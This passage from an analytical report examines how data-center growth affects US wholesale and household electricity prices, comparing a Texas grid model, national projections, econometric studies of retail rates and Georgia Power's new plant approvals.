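A much larger number has circulated since September 2025, when Bloomberg reported that wholesale prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. Bloomberg reviewed prices at tens of thousands of locations, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). It compared April 2020 with April 2025 at individual nodes, which are points on the grid with their own wholesale price, according to McCullough's PolitiFact fact-check, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (2026).

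This is the total change in price over those five years, from all causes. It isn't compared with an estimate of what the price would have been without data centers. April 2020 was also an unusual starting point. It was the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, demand was low, and natural gas cost about half as much as in April 2025. EIA says gas prices tend to be the biggest factor in the price of power.

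Suppose the price at one node rises 267%, from $15 to $55 per megawatt-hour. If more expensive gas and the closure of a nearby plant would have raised it to $45 anyway, the data centers added the last $10, making power 22% more expensive than it would otherwise have been. The 267% is also the largest increase Bloomberg found, so it isn't typical of places near data centers.

In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote that electricity bills near data centers had gone up by as much as 267%. PolitiFact rated this "Mostly False" because the figure refers to wholesale prices. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, said that supply makes up only 30% to 50% of a bill. Utilities also generally buy power at an average price for a large zone, so households beside a data center don't pay the wholesale price at that point on the grid. Household prices in Washington, D.C., have risen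 especially fast, by 94% from March 2021 to March 2026.

### A model of 371 data-center projects in Texas

The November 2026 model by Zhou and colleagues, from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, includes 371 data-center projects that Texas may add by 2030, with a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts. The projects would use 33 to 38 gigawatts at all hours, on a grid where other demand varies between about 35 and 85 gigawatts.

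Zhou and colleagues calculate the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines that can meet demand, with and without the data centers. They model May through October in three-hour steps, using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023. With 2023 weather, the data centers raise the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. This 43% increase adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to household rates.

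Transmission adds another 0.52 cents. Zhou and colleagues use a separate, more detailed model of the power lines to estimate that the grid would need $32.4 billion of upgrades, which would cost customers $2.7 billion a year. They divide the annual cost among customers according to each one's demand at the four summer peaks. Data centers would pay about $0.8 billion, or 30%, even though their demand is the reason for all the upgrades in the model.

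The total increase is 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 10% of the 2024 rate of 16.7 cents. The household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $15 more each month, or $89 over the six months. A Texas home that uses 1,500 kilowatt-hours in a hot month would pay almost $25 more that month.

| Assumptions | Increase, cents per kWh | Monthly cost for 900 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weather, new gas plants only at existing gas sites | 1.64 | $14.80 |
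| The same, across all five weather years | 1.28 to 2.26 | $11.50 to $20.30 |
| 2023 weather, gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.92 | $8.30 |

The amount of new transmission needed depends heavily on where companies can build gas plants. In the main case, they can add gas plants only at sites that already have one, and 35% of the data-center demand is in places without such a site. Power then has to travel farther, and the model adds 27.2 gigawatts of transmission capacity on average. When gas plants can also go beside the data centers, it adds only 5.4 gigawatts. This advantage mostly disappears if the plants beside data centers cost 50% more than the others.

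### Why the Texas figures could be too low or too high

The range across weather years understates the uncertainty, because the result depends heavily on how the model treats a few hours of shortage. New plants have to recover their construction costs from energy prices, and in the model they earn much of this money in one to three periods per season, each three hours long, when prices go far above $5,000 per megawatt-hour. Zhou and colleagues exclude everything above the $5,000 cap from the household figure. Including it would make the wholesale increase with 2023 weather about 2.4 to 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.12.

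They also tried an approximation of ERCOT's actual rule, which raises prices gradually as reserves run low. The wholesale increase was then 0.81 cents with 2023 weather and 2.34 to 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. Adding transmission would bring the increase in those four years to roughly 2.8 to 3.5 cents, or $25 to $32 a month for the example household. If ERCOT's pricing rule works as it does in the model, the main estimate is too low for most years.

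Households also tend to use the most power when it is most expensive. The 1.12 cents is an average over all hours. Weighting each hour by how much electricity existing customers use raises the average to 1.53 cents.

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. In the model, new plants have to recover a full year's costs in six months, which may inflate the summer prices, and no data center generates its own power or reduces its use when supply is tight. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as modeled impacts, not forecasts of actual bills. Texas retailers often sell power at a fixed price, so many households would see an increase only when their contracts end.

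### How many of the projects will open

Most important, the 1.64-cent estimate assumes that developers complete every announced project by 2030. Zhou and colleagues counted only 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts as already operating. The real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited by Life:Powered, counted 3.4 gigawatts operating and 4.7 under construction. Nearly 29 gigawatts more were only planned.

In August 2026 Texas paused new data-center connections during an audit ordered by Governor Greg Abbott. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). In September the U.S. Energy Information Administration cut its forecast of 2027 electricity sales in Texas and three neighboring states by 4.7%. James Burke, head of the power company Vistra, said in November that speculation by developers had inflated the list of requested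 connections, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

A smaller build-out would cost households less, but the savings would not be proportional. With a quarter of the data-center capacity, the model gives a wholesale increase of 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $6 a month for the example household. The increase is 0.71 cents with half the capacity and 0.76 cents with three quarters. According to Zhou and colleagues, the increase before they apply the cap depends mainly on the cost of new plants. Once demand requires new plants, prices have to be high enough to pay for them, and adding more plants of the same kind changes the price much less.

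### How the national projections compare

NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) summarizes a nationwide projection by a team from North Carolina State University, Carnegie Mellon University and two other universities. The team divided the 48 contiguous states into 26 regions and modeled which power plants would open and run as demand grows. The team projected that by 2030, data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise wholesale prices by 6% to 29% on average, compared with a future without data center growth. The increase would reach 57% in some regions. Virginia, eastern North Carolina, western Texas and several states in PJM would have some of the largest increases.

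At a wholesale price of $48 per megawatt-hour, an increase of 6% to 29% comes to about $2.60 to $12.50 a month for the household using 900 kilowatt-hours, and an increase of 57% comes to about $25. The percentages describe wholesale prices, although the university's headline refers to power bills. An earlier version of the work projected increases of 8% nationally and up to 25% in northern Virginia, according to Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025).

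Spreading data centers more evenly across the country would reduce the regional peaks but hardly change the national average. How much wholesale prices rise depends heavily on the price of natural gas. The NC State team also finds that bringing back federal incentives for renewable power would limit the increase.

A working paper by Olivier Darmouni, Clemens Lehner and Yuqi Zhang, described in HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), projects the effects of data centers to 2035. In its model, wholesale prices rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if no new power plants open. Texas gets about 40% less data-center load than Virginia and the Carolinas, but its economic loss is twice as large because the next plants needed there are more expensive.

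| Model | Place and year | Can extra plants open to serve the data centers? | Rise in wholesale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Texas, 2027 | No | 79% |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, 2028 | No | 20% to 50% |
| HEC Paris | Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, 2035 | No | 20% to 40% |
| NC State | United States, 2030 | Yes | 6% to 29% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer of 2030 | Yes | 43% |

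These percentages measure different things. EIA's 79% is the effect of growth beyond what its forecast already includes, while Kay and colleagues compare a future with data centers to one without any. The two national projections overlap, and the lower one assumes companies can build power plants in response to demand.

The models differ most on what happens once new plants open. In the working paper from HEC Paris, building enough local supply brings the economic losses close to zero. In the Texas model, prices stay well above what they would be without data centers because they have to cover the cost of the new plants. Current cost estimates for an efficient gas plant are 65% higher than projections from before 2022, according to the HEC Paris paper.

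Prices in the summer of 2026 were too low to pay for many such plants. Nieboer, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, writes that a few days at around $70 per megawatt-hour won't finance them and that developers would need long-term contracts at about that price. EIA's February forecast implies a Texas price of about $47 for 2027.

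## What studies of actual rates have found

Some studies compare the rates customers have actually paid in places that gained many data centers and places that gained few, instead of modeling wholesale prices. One finds that data centers cut the average household's rate by about 6%, while others find increases of up to about 4%.

### How new load can lower rates

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. Fuel and other variable costs come to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The fixed costs add 10 cents, so the rate is 14 cents.

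New data centers then increase sales by a quarter. If serving them requires another $15 million a year for plants and wires, the utility spreads $115 million in fixed costs over 1.25 billion kilowatt-hours. The rate falls to 13.2 cents, and a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month saves about $7 a month. If the plants and wires cost $40 million a year instead, the rate rises to 15.2 cents and the household pays almost $11 more. The break-even point is $25 million, which raises fixed costs by a quarter, the same proportion as sales.

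The price of energy can change this result. Suppose the new fixed costs are $15 million, but the extra electricity comes from plants that cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to run. A vertically integrated utility pays 6 cents only for the extra electricity, so its average variable cost rises to 4.4 cents and its rate still falls, to 13.6 cents. In a restructured state, all the electricity costs 6 cents, so the rate rises to 15.2 cents, even though the data centers and the new equipment are the same.

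The result for households also depends on what the data centers pay, since large customers usually pay a lower rate. Suppose they pay 9 cents in the original example, where energy costs 4 cents and the new equipment costs $15 million. They pay $22.5 million a year in total, of which $10 million covers their energy and $12.5 million goes toward the equipment. Other customers have to cover the remaining $2.5 million, so their rate rises to 14.25 cents, even though the average price across all customers falls to 13.2 cents. The data centers would have to pay at least 10 cents to leave other customers no worse off.

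### States where demand has grown

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle have compared growth in electricity demand with electricity prices state by state. In their 2026 data, the average inflation-adjusted price generally fell in the states where demand grew most from 2019 to 2025. North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska fit this pattern.

An earlier version of the research, which ended in 2024, found that demand in North Dakota grew by almost 40% and the real average price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Virginia, demand grew by 14% and the price fell by 1 cent, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025).

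The PJM region is the exception, where the laboratory did not find that load growth went with lower prices. Beer and colleagues also note this exception. The fixed-cost argument is weakest where there is little spare capacity and many utilities buy power at a market price, and PJM meets both conditions.

The link is also weaker for residential prices than for the average price across all customers. This may be partly because adding customers who pay low rates lowers the average even if no existing customer's rate changes. Suppose half of a state's electricity goes to households at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and half to businesses at 10 cents, for an average of 13 cents. If data centers then add a quarter to total sales and pay 8 cents, the average falls to 12 cents. North Dakota's households therefore probably saved less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

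Even a strong link between load growth and low prices wouldn't prove that load growth lowers prices. Companies that use a lot of electricity look for places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap. High prices also reduce sales, because some customers install solar panels, use less electricity or move away. California, with its wildfire costs and rooftop solar, is an example. Both effects would link load growth to low prices even if new data centers and factories hadn't lowered anyone's rate.

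### The EPRI study

A June 2026 paper tries to solve this problem. Two of its three authors work at EPRI, which utilities fund, and the third works at Watershed, a climate-software company. Utilities generally benefit from selling more electricity, so EPRI's funders have an interest in the subject.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) relates the price households paid for electricity to the data-center capacity added since 2015, for each of the 48 contiguous states and each year from 2015 to 2024. Developers added 21.3 gigawatts of data centers over those ten years, excluding cryptocurrency mining.

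A simple comparison would mislead if developers chose states partly for their electricity prices. The researchers therefore use what economists call an instrument, something that brought data centers to some states and not others but had nothing to do with the price of power. Their instrument is the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947. Telecommunications companies later laid much of the country's fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fast fiber connections.

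The calculation first uses highway length to predict how much data-center capacity a state would have, given its population, economic output, household electricity sales and region. It then tests whether states with more predicted capacity have lower residential electricity prices. The highway lengths date from 1947, before data centers existed, so the predicted capacity shouldn't depend on developers' search for cheap electricity.

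Watten and colleagues find that a 10% increase in data-center capacity lowers residential prices by about 0.4%. They calculate that data-center growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by about 6%. On the $156 monthly bill in the earlier examples, that would save about $9. The effects on commercial and industrial prices are much smaller.

The 6% corresponds to a larger increase in data centers than the paper's wording suggests. The paper describes the growth in the average household's state as 160%, but according to a footnote, this is a difference of 1.6 on a scale that works like a logarithm, which means almost fivefold growth. For the same reason, the paper's figure of 3.5% for each doubling should be closer to 2.4%.

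The paper also tests whether households subsidize businesses. When a state's electricity sales to commercial and industrial customers rose 10%, its households tended to pay about 1% less per kilowatt-hour. This is evidence against widespread cost-shifting, but, as with the Berkeley Lab data, the correlation may arise because businesses use less electricity when prices rise.

The paper's data on large utilities show how serious that problem can be. When a utility's sales to businesses grew by 1%, its total costs fell by about 0.5%. Watten and colleagues say they can think of no theoretical reason why selling more would lower total costs, and they suggest that some businesses leave when prices rise. This could also explain why household payments fall as business sales grow.

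### How reliable the 6% is

The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where companies built data centers. Its F statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8 in the main estimate, and researchers usually want it to be above 10. The paper therefore uses a test that remains reliable with a weak instrument. The test rejects an increase in prices, but the range for the decrease is wide, from 1.4% to 12.1%, compared with a main estimate of 3.5%.

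This test can't help if the highway plan is related to electricity prices in some other way. The method in effect divides a difference in prices by a difference in data-center capacity. Suppose states with 10% more planned highway have 10% more data-center capacity and 0.35% lower prices. The estimate is then a 0.035% price cut for each 1% of extra capacity. If more highway also brings factories and warehouses that share the cost of the grid, the estimate for data centers wrongly includes their effect on prices. This error is larger when the link between highways and data centers is weak, because the price difference is then divided by a smaller difference in capacity.

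Watten and colleagues control for population and economic output to block these other routes. But two states with the same population and output can still differ in land area, kinds of industry and distance between customers, all of which affect the cost of electricity. It isn't obvious whether the resulting error makes the estimate too high or too low.

A related difficulty is that the 1947 plan never changes, so the paper's main estimate has to compare states within the same region rather than each state with its own past. If states with more planned highway already had cheaper electricity before data centers arrived, the method could wrongly attribute that difference to data centers. It would help to know whether those states had lower prices in, say, 2000, but the paper doesn't test this.

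The regional comparison also largely leaves out some of the most important states. The paper divides the country into 16 regions, and California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region. The key comparison is between states in the same region with different highway lengths, so these four contribute almost nothing to it. The paper reports that dropping California barely changes the result, but this check is not very informative because California contributed so little to begin with. Virginia, which has the most data centers, is compared only with North and South Carolina.

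Other calculations in the same paper give much smaller effects. Comparing each state with its own past, without using the highway plan, gives a price cut of about 0.5% for the same growth in data centers, or less than $1 a month. Comparing year-to-year changes in prices with year-to-year changes in data centers gives an effect of zero, with or without the highway plan. The uncertainty is about 0.2% in either direction, and the highway plan is a strong instrument in this version, with an F-statistic of 97.

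Watten and colleagues take this to mean that lower prices need time to develop, which is reasonable because utilities change rates slowly and new plants and lines last for decades. But permanent differences between states would also produce a large effect in the main estimate and none in the yearly changes. The effect is about half as large when they use only the years 2019 to 2024, which would reduce the 6% to about 3% for the same growth.

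The comparison of states within a region shows almost no effect without the highway plan, and an effect about 35 times as large with it. The direction of this correction is also surprising, because the larger number can be correct only if data centers tended to go to states where electricity was relatively expensive or becoming so. The paper first offers the opposite possibility, that developers look for cheap power, which would make the simple comparison too favorable to data centers. To explain its actual result, the paper suggests that developers want a fast connection above all and that utilities able to provide one may have higher costs, but it calls this explanation speculative.

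A 6% cut is also hard to explain by spreading fixed costs over more demand. Watten and colleagues estimate that on a grid with spare capacity, 10% more demand should lower average prices by 5%. Data centers used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, a little more than twice their share five years earlier. Their growth added roughly 2.5% to national demand, which at that rate would lower prices by a little over 1%. A 6% cut would require demand to grow by about 12%. Data centers may have added that much in Virginia, where they use over 20% of the electricity, but not in most states.

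Cheap new power plants could have lowered prices further. The paper argues that new plants often cost less per kilowatt-hour than the existing mix because wind, solar and gas technology has improved. It calculates that building a new gas plant costs less than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, even after the recent 60% rise in construction costs and with a reserve for peak demand. Adding about 4 cents for energy still gives a total well below the average retail price. But this calculation leaves out new power lines and applies most directly to utilities that own their plants. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a large increase in demand can cost customers more in a restructured market.

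The paper's measure of growth adds to these doubts. It treats a state that goes from 10 to 50 megawatts of new data centers the same as one that goes from 1,000 to 5,000, because both have grown fivefold. In most states, an extra 40 megawatts is far too little to lower rates noticeably.

State averages also hide differences between utilities, since one with many data centers may charge a very different rate from a small town's own utility in the same state. The price data leave out households that buy electricity from one company and delivery from another, an arrangement found mainly in restructured states. These households account for only about 7% of residential sales nationwide, but many are directly exposed to market prices.

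### Effects across state lines and after 2024

The study is least informative about the effects described in the Tom's Guide article, which reach people far from a data center. If data centers in Virginia raise prices in both Virginia and Maryland, a comparison of the two states won't show the increase.

Watten and colleagues test whether data centers affect prices across state lines by adding up the data centers in each state's neighbors. They find a small price increase that could easily be due to chance. But the highway plan hardly predicts data centers in this version (F = 0.7), and the range of uncertainty is unlimited, so the test was too weak to find even a large effect. EPRI's summary, which Watten and colleagues also wrote, nevertheless lists "no evidence that data centers have cross-border impacts" among its findings.

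The method also can't detect nationwide effects, such as higher natural gas prices. The paper expects this effect to be small, because generating power for data centers took only about 2% of the gas used in the United States in 2024. Its argument relies partly on exports, which tie American gas prices to a much larger world market. The paper notes that this link broke again in 2026, when the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz left export terminals with no room to ship more gas. Extra demand at home could therefore have raised gas prices more in 2026 than in the years the study covers.

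The data end in December 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect and before most of the recent increase in real rates. Watten and colleagues warn that their findings come from a period of relatively modest construction and may not apply to the much larger data centers now under development. Growth raises rates if shortages of gas turbines and transformers make new supply more expensive than existing supply, or if utilities build for data centers that don't arrive.

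The paper is good evidence that data centers did not cause unusually large rate increases through 2024 in states with many of them, but much weaker evidence that they cut rates by 6%. Its comparison of states with their own past found a cut of about 0.5%. That estimate is more believable because it doesn't depend on the highway plan, though it would also miss any effect shared between states.

### Studies of individual utilities

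A working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, uses data from 2020 to 2025 on 385 data centers and on prices at the 42 individual utilities that serve them. Market Business News reports that new data centers added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices at these utilities and $5.40 to industrial prices.

For the household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, $1.70 per megawatt-hour comes to about $1.50 a month and is about 4% of the increase in residential prices over those years. The Washington Post used the 4% figure to report that data centers are probably having only a small effect, according to Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Nationally, the average residential price rose from $131.71 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to $173.53 in 2025, according to the University of Florida.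 The $1.70 is 4.1% of that increase and about 1% of the 2025 price.

Rana and Netessine describe two methods on the Kleinman Center's project page, *Watts Behind the AI Revolution*. Difference-in-differences compares the change in prices at utilities that gained data centers with the change at other utilities. Suppose one utility's rate rises from 13 to 17.2 cents after data centers open, while rates at similar utilities without new data centers rise from 13 to 17 cents. The method attributes the 0.2-cent difference to the data centers. Synthetic control compares each utility that gained data centers with a weighted mix of others whose prices had moved in the same way before the data centers opened.

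Both methods avoid the main weakness of the highway plan because a utility's long-standing high or low rates don't affect the result. But if a utility was going to raise its rates anyway when a data center opened, perhaps to replace old equipment, both methods would wrongly attribute that increase to the data center. If the utility's costs were falling, both methods would underestimate the data center's effect on rates.

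The larger effect on industrial prices is plausible. The cost of local wires makes up much of a household's rate but less of a factory's, so industrial rates follow the price of energy more closely. But data centers are also industrial or commercial customers, depending on the state, so part of the $5.40 could reflect what the new data centers pay rather than an increase for existing factories.

The paper found price increases associated with colocation centers, which rent space and equipment to other businesses, but no clear increase from data centers belonging to the largest technology companies. This may be because large technology companies choose utilities that can serve them easily, or because they sign contracts that cover more of the cost. Their data centers could still raise prices at a utility with less suitable equipment.

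Residential prices also rose less at utilities that already served large industrial customers and at those that used their equipment more heavily before the data centers came. The first result makes sense because these utilities have experience with large connections and the related contracts. The second is harder to explain, because if data centers help households mainly by using idle equipment, prices should have risen least where the most equipment was idle.

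Netessine was an Amazon Scholar, a part-time researcher at the company, until April 2026. Market Business News reports that Harvard says the authors received no research funding from the companies they discuss.

The University of Southern California study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt, which Bot Mutiny contrasted with Cornell's, also finds a small increase. Using retail prices from 2015 to 2025, it links a doubling of a utility's data-center capacity to a 0.62% increase in residential prices. That is about $1.00 to $1.06 per megawatt-hour, or just over 90 cents a month for the household using 900 kilowatt-hours, according to NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*. NCEA is a think tank, and Hiatt helped write its summary, subtitled "Don't Blame the Data Centers".

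The increase appeared mainly at rural cooperatives and city-owned utilities. The study found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of retail customers. A data center can be very large compared with a cooperative's other customers, and small utilities may have fewer long-term contracts to protect them from higher market prices.

Ryu and Hiatt found a larger effect on wholesale prices. In 55 pricing zones across PJM, Texas and two other regional markets, the price rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center opened. Some of this increase may not have reached retail rates by 2025, which could explain why a study of retail prices found a smaller effect.

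NCEA acknowledges that the retail result is an association and doesn't prove causation. It gives the example of a growing region that attracts data centers while its utility also has to pay for aging equipment and a larger population. That would make the effect of data centers look larger than it is. NCEA also says the effects could grow as the grid runs closer to its limits.

### Counties where the effect is easier to isolate

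*The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (2026), by Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng, uses difference-in-differences to compare counties before and after a data center opens. It finds a clear increase in electricity prices only in some counties.

Comparing counties can miss a data center's effect on rates because a utility often charges the same rate in many counties. Suppose a utility serves ten counties and a data center opens in one. If the utility raises its rate by 3% everywhere as a result, every household pays 3% more, but a comparison of the ten counties would find no effect because rates rose equally in all of them.

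Yue and Zeng therefore look separately at counties that share their utility with fewer neighbors. In those counties, the average price across all customers rose by about 5.0% after a data center opened. Industrial rates rose by 6.6%, and residential and commercial rates by 3.6% each. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* gives only the 5% figure, which overstates the increase for households. An increase of 3.6% would add about $5.60 to a monthly bill of $156.

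These results address a weakness in the larger comparisons, but they describe an unusual group of places. A utility that covers few counties is likely to be small, so a single data center can force it to buy a lot of new equipment or expensive power. The Southern California study also found its increases at small utilities. The 3.6% figure is therefore probably too high for customers of a large company such as Dominion. It also measures the effect of a data center opening without distinguishing well between a modest server building and one that uses as much power as a city.

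Developers may choose a county because it is growing or because its utility has already begun to expand, and either could raise rates on its own. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) criticize Yue and Zeng's approach for this reason and use instrumental variables instead, as the EPRI study does.

Using data from 1995 to 2020, Alvarez and colleagues find that growth in data centers raised local electricity prices. Their first instrument combines a county's distance from the nearest long-distance fiber connection with the growth of data centers in China. The second combines the county's share of the US urban, college-educated population in 1980 with the growth of data centers in the rest of the world. They reason that worldwide demand for computing should bring more data centers to counties that already had good connections and skilled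 workers, whatever their electricity prices.

One study that uses the location of fiber finds higher prices, and another that uses highways, because fiber runs along them, finds lower ones. When Alvarez and colleagues compare only counties in the same state, the estimated positive effect also falls from 0.009 to 0.001, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The 0.009 estimate may therefore mostly reflect faster price growth in states such as California and New York, which have many educated city residents and good fiber connections but also had other reasons for rising rates.

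The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the paper's units are probably wrong. It treats price changes as percentages and gives an average increase of 0.038, or 3.8%, between 1995 and 2020. American electricity prices rose by more than 50% over those years, or nearly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the 0.038 is almost certainly in dollars. Instead of a logarithm, the paper uses a formula that barely changes very small numbers, such as 0.07 for a price of 7 cents, so the results stay roughly in dollars.

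The unit matters because the paper also estimates that having a data center at all raises the price by 0.039. If that is a proportional change, it would be about 4 percent, close to the Georgia Tech result. If it is in dollars, it would be 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $35 a month for the household using 900 kilowatt-hours, which is implausibly large for the small data centers of that period. According to the summary of a revised version, the effects on electricity prices "emerge later" (Alvarez and colleagues).

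### Reviews by consulting firms

Consulting firms have produced some of the most frequently cited work, but they mostly review existing evidence. In their E3 report for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, Beer and colleagues note that some of the largest rate increases came where load had fallen. They describe the Georgia Tech increase as small and say it needs further investigation before it is applied to today's large clusters. They also find that load growth, mainly from data centers, contributed to the jump in PJM's capacity price for 2025/26.

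*Retail rate trends in the US* (Charles River Associates, September 2025) discusses likely reasons for past price increases and looks more closely at several regions, but it doesn't estimate how much of the increase each reason accounts for. It offers useful ideas about what to measure but adds little to the statistical evidence.

### Why the results differ

The table converts the estimates to a monthly amount for a household with a $156 bill. It includes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper's October 2026 estimate that data centers had raised residential rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

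| Study | Places or data | What the estimate measures | Effect on residential rates | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Growth in data centers, 2019–2024 | −6% | −$9 |
| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Doubling of a utility's data-center capacity | +0.62% | +$0.90 |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | Data centers added over the period | +0.17 cents per kWh | +$1.50 |
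| MIT working paper | United States | Data centers' effect on residential rates | +2.1% | +$3 |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties that share a utility with few others | Opening of a data center | +3.6% | +$5.60 |

Some of these results are consistent with each other. A data center can raise rates at a small cooperative that has to buy new equipment and lower them at a large utility with spare capacity. A study of mostly large utilities will therefore find an average effect on rates close to zero, while one that concentrates on small utilities will find an increase. The period studied also matters, because spare capacity was more common in 2015 than in 2025. A study that starts earlier includes more years in which existing plants could serve a new customer.

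The studies also measure growth differently. A doubling may mean one more building for a utility with very few data centers, but it would mean thousands of megawatts for Dominion. Multiplying the 0.62% by the number of doublings expected in Northern Virginia therefore wouldn't give a reliable forecast.

The comparisons between states, utilities and counties also miss costs that a whole region shares, which matters more for the Tom's Guide claim. Suppose two neighboring utilities both charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centers open in the first one's territory. The data centers raise the regional price of capacity and energy, which adds 1 cent to both rates. They also help pay the first utility's fixed costs, which lowers its rate by 0.3 cents. The first utility now charges 15.7 cents and the second 16. A researcher who compares the two will conclude that data centers lowered rates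 by 0.3 cents, although households at both utilities pay more than before.

The wholesale model by Kay and colleagues includes the regional price increase but leaves out the fixed costs that data centers help pay. The retail studies include those fixed costs but miss most of the regional increase. Neither approach alone gives the full effect on a household's bill, and adding their results would be unreliable because they cover different places and years.

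Even newer data will be misleading if researchers compare places in the same market. Virginia's data centers helped raise the capacity prices that increased bills in New Jersey in June 2025, but those prices had much less effect on Dominion's customers in Virginia. In a comparison of the two states, Virginia's data centers would appear to have kept rates down, partly because of this difference.

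## Georgia's new power plants and the risk of building too much

A utility that owns its power plants can largely shield its customers from capacity auctions, but those customers may have to pay for plants that nobody needs. Georgia has no capacity auction. Georgia Power, a vertically integrated utility with 2.8 million customers, is building plants mainly for data centers. The five elected members of the Georgia Public Service Commission decide what the utility can build and how much it can charge.

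### How customers repay a power plant

Georgia Power first asks the commission to certify a plant, which means approving its construction at an expected cost. Financing costs build up during construction and become part of the plant's value. After the plant opens, that value goes into the rate base at the next rate case, and customers start to repay it:

annual charge = (cost not yet repaid × allowed return) + (original cost ÷ years of service)

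If a gas plant costs $2 billion, runs for 45 years and earns a 7% return (an illustrative rate), customers pay $184 million in the first year, including the $140 million return. The annual charge falls to $48 million in the last year as they pay off the plant. In total, they pay $5.2 billion, or 2.6 times the construction cost. The ratio is similar for Georgia Power's new plants. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, written for the commission's staff, Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) estimate that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the plants' lives for a $20 billion investment.

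Part of the return pays interest on the utility's debt, and the rest is profit for shareholders. Georgia Power earns much less when it buys power from someone else's plant. Its December 2025 agreement with the commission's staff, Georgia PSC's *Stipulation*, allows it to add $2.65 a year for each kilowatt it buys, or $2.65 million a year for 1,000 megawatts. The company therefore has a financial reason to expect high demand and to meet it with its own plants.

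### What the commission approved

In December 2025 the commission voted 5–0 to certify 9,885 megawatts of new supply, about 60% of Georgia Power's peak demand in summer 2024. The company will own 7,065 megawatts of it, slightly more than half from new gas plants and the rest from batteries, a few of them paired with solar panels. It will buy the remaining 2,821 megawatts from other companies, mostly from existing gas plants.

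Georgia Power told federal securities regulators that its own plants would cost at least $16 billion, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025). The $20 billion figure in the staff testimony is probably higher because it includes financing costs and property taxes during construction. Neither figure includes purchased power or the large transmission lines that the data centers will need.

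Newsome and colleagues calculated that the whole package would cost $3.4 billion a year by 2031. Spread evenly over all the electricity Georgia Power expects to sell that year, this is about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $20 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the amount the company treats as typical. Households would pay less if data centers paid more than the average per kilowatt-hour, and more if the data centers didn't come, because the cost would be spread over fewer sales.

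Households have paid little or nothing for these plants so far. Most of the plants will open between 2028 and 2030, and the commission has frozen base rates, which cover everything except items such as fuel, through the end of 2028. *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026) reports that six earlier increases added about $43 to monthly bills. The public broadcaster GPB attributes the rise in bills to more expensive natural gas, two new nuclear reactors and other costs. In June 2026 the average household's bill fell by about $4 a month.

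### What "downward pressure" means

In exchange for the approval, Georgia Power agreed to file its 2028 rate case in a way that puts at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on the typical household's bill from 2029 to 2031. The reduction is measured against what the bill would otherwise have been, so bills could still rise. A typical bill was more than $175 a month in mid-2025. If other costs would have raised it to $200 by 2029, an $8.50 reduction would bring it to $191.50, still about $16.50 more than in mid-2025.

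In a rate case, the commission can subtract the revenue it expects from data centers before it decides how much everyone else must pay. The agreement sets a minimum for that expected revenue. If data centers pay less than the minimum, Georgia Power loses the difference. Robert Trokey, the director of the commission's electric unit, told GPB (2025) that bills could fall further if data centers pay more.

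This protects households, but only for three years. Two of the new gas plants are due to open in November 2029 and another a year later, so the guarantee covers about two years or less of their 45-year lives. The agreement also sets a minimum for revenue but no limit on how much the new plants and lines can add to the costs that the commission divides among customers.

Georgia Power's *Stipulated agreement reached to help keep electricity affordable* (2025) bases the $8.50 on at least $556 million a year in revenue from large customers. That revenue works out to $8.50 only if the company divides it over about 65 billion kilowatt-hours, while the staff's $20 is an average over 166 billion. Subtracting $8.50 from $20 therefore doesn't give the net effect on a household.

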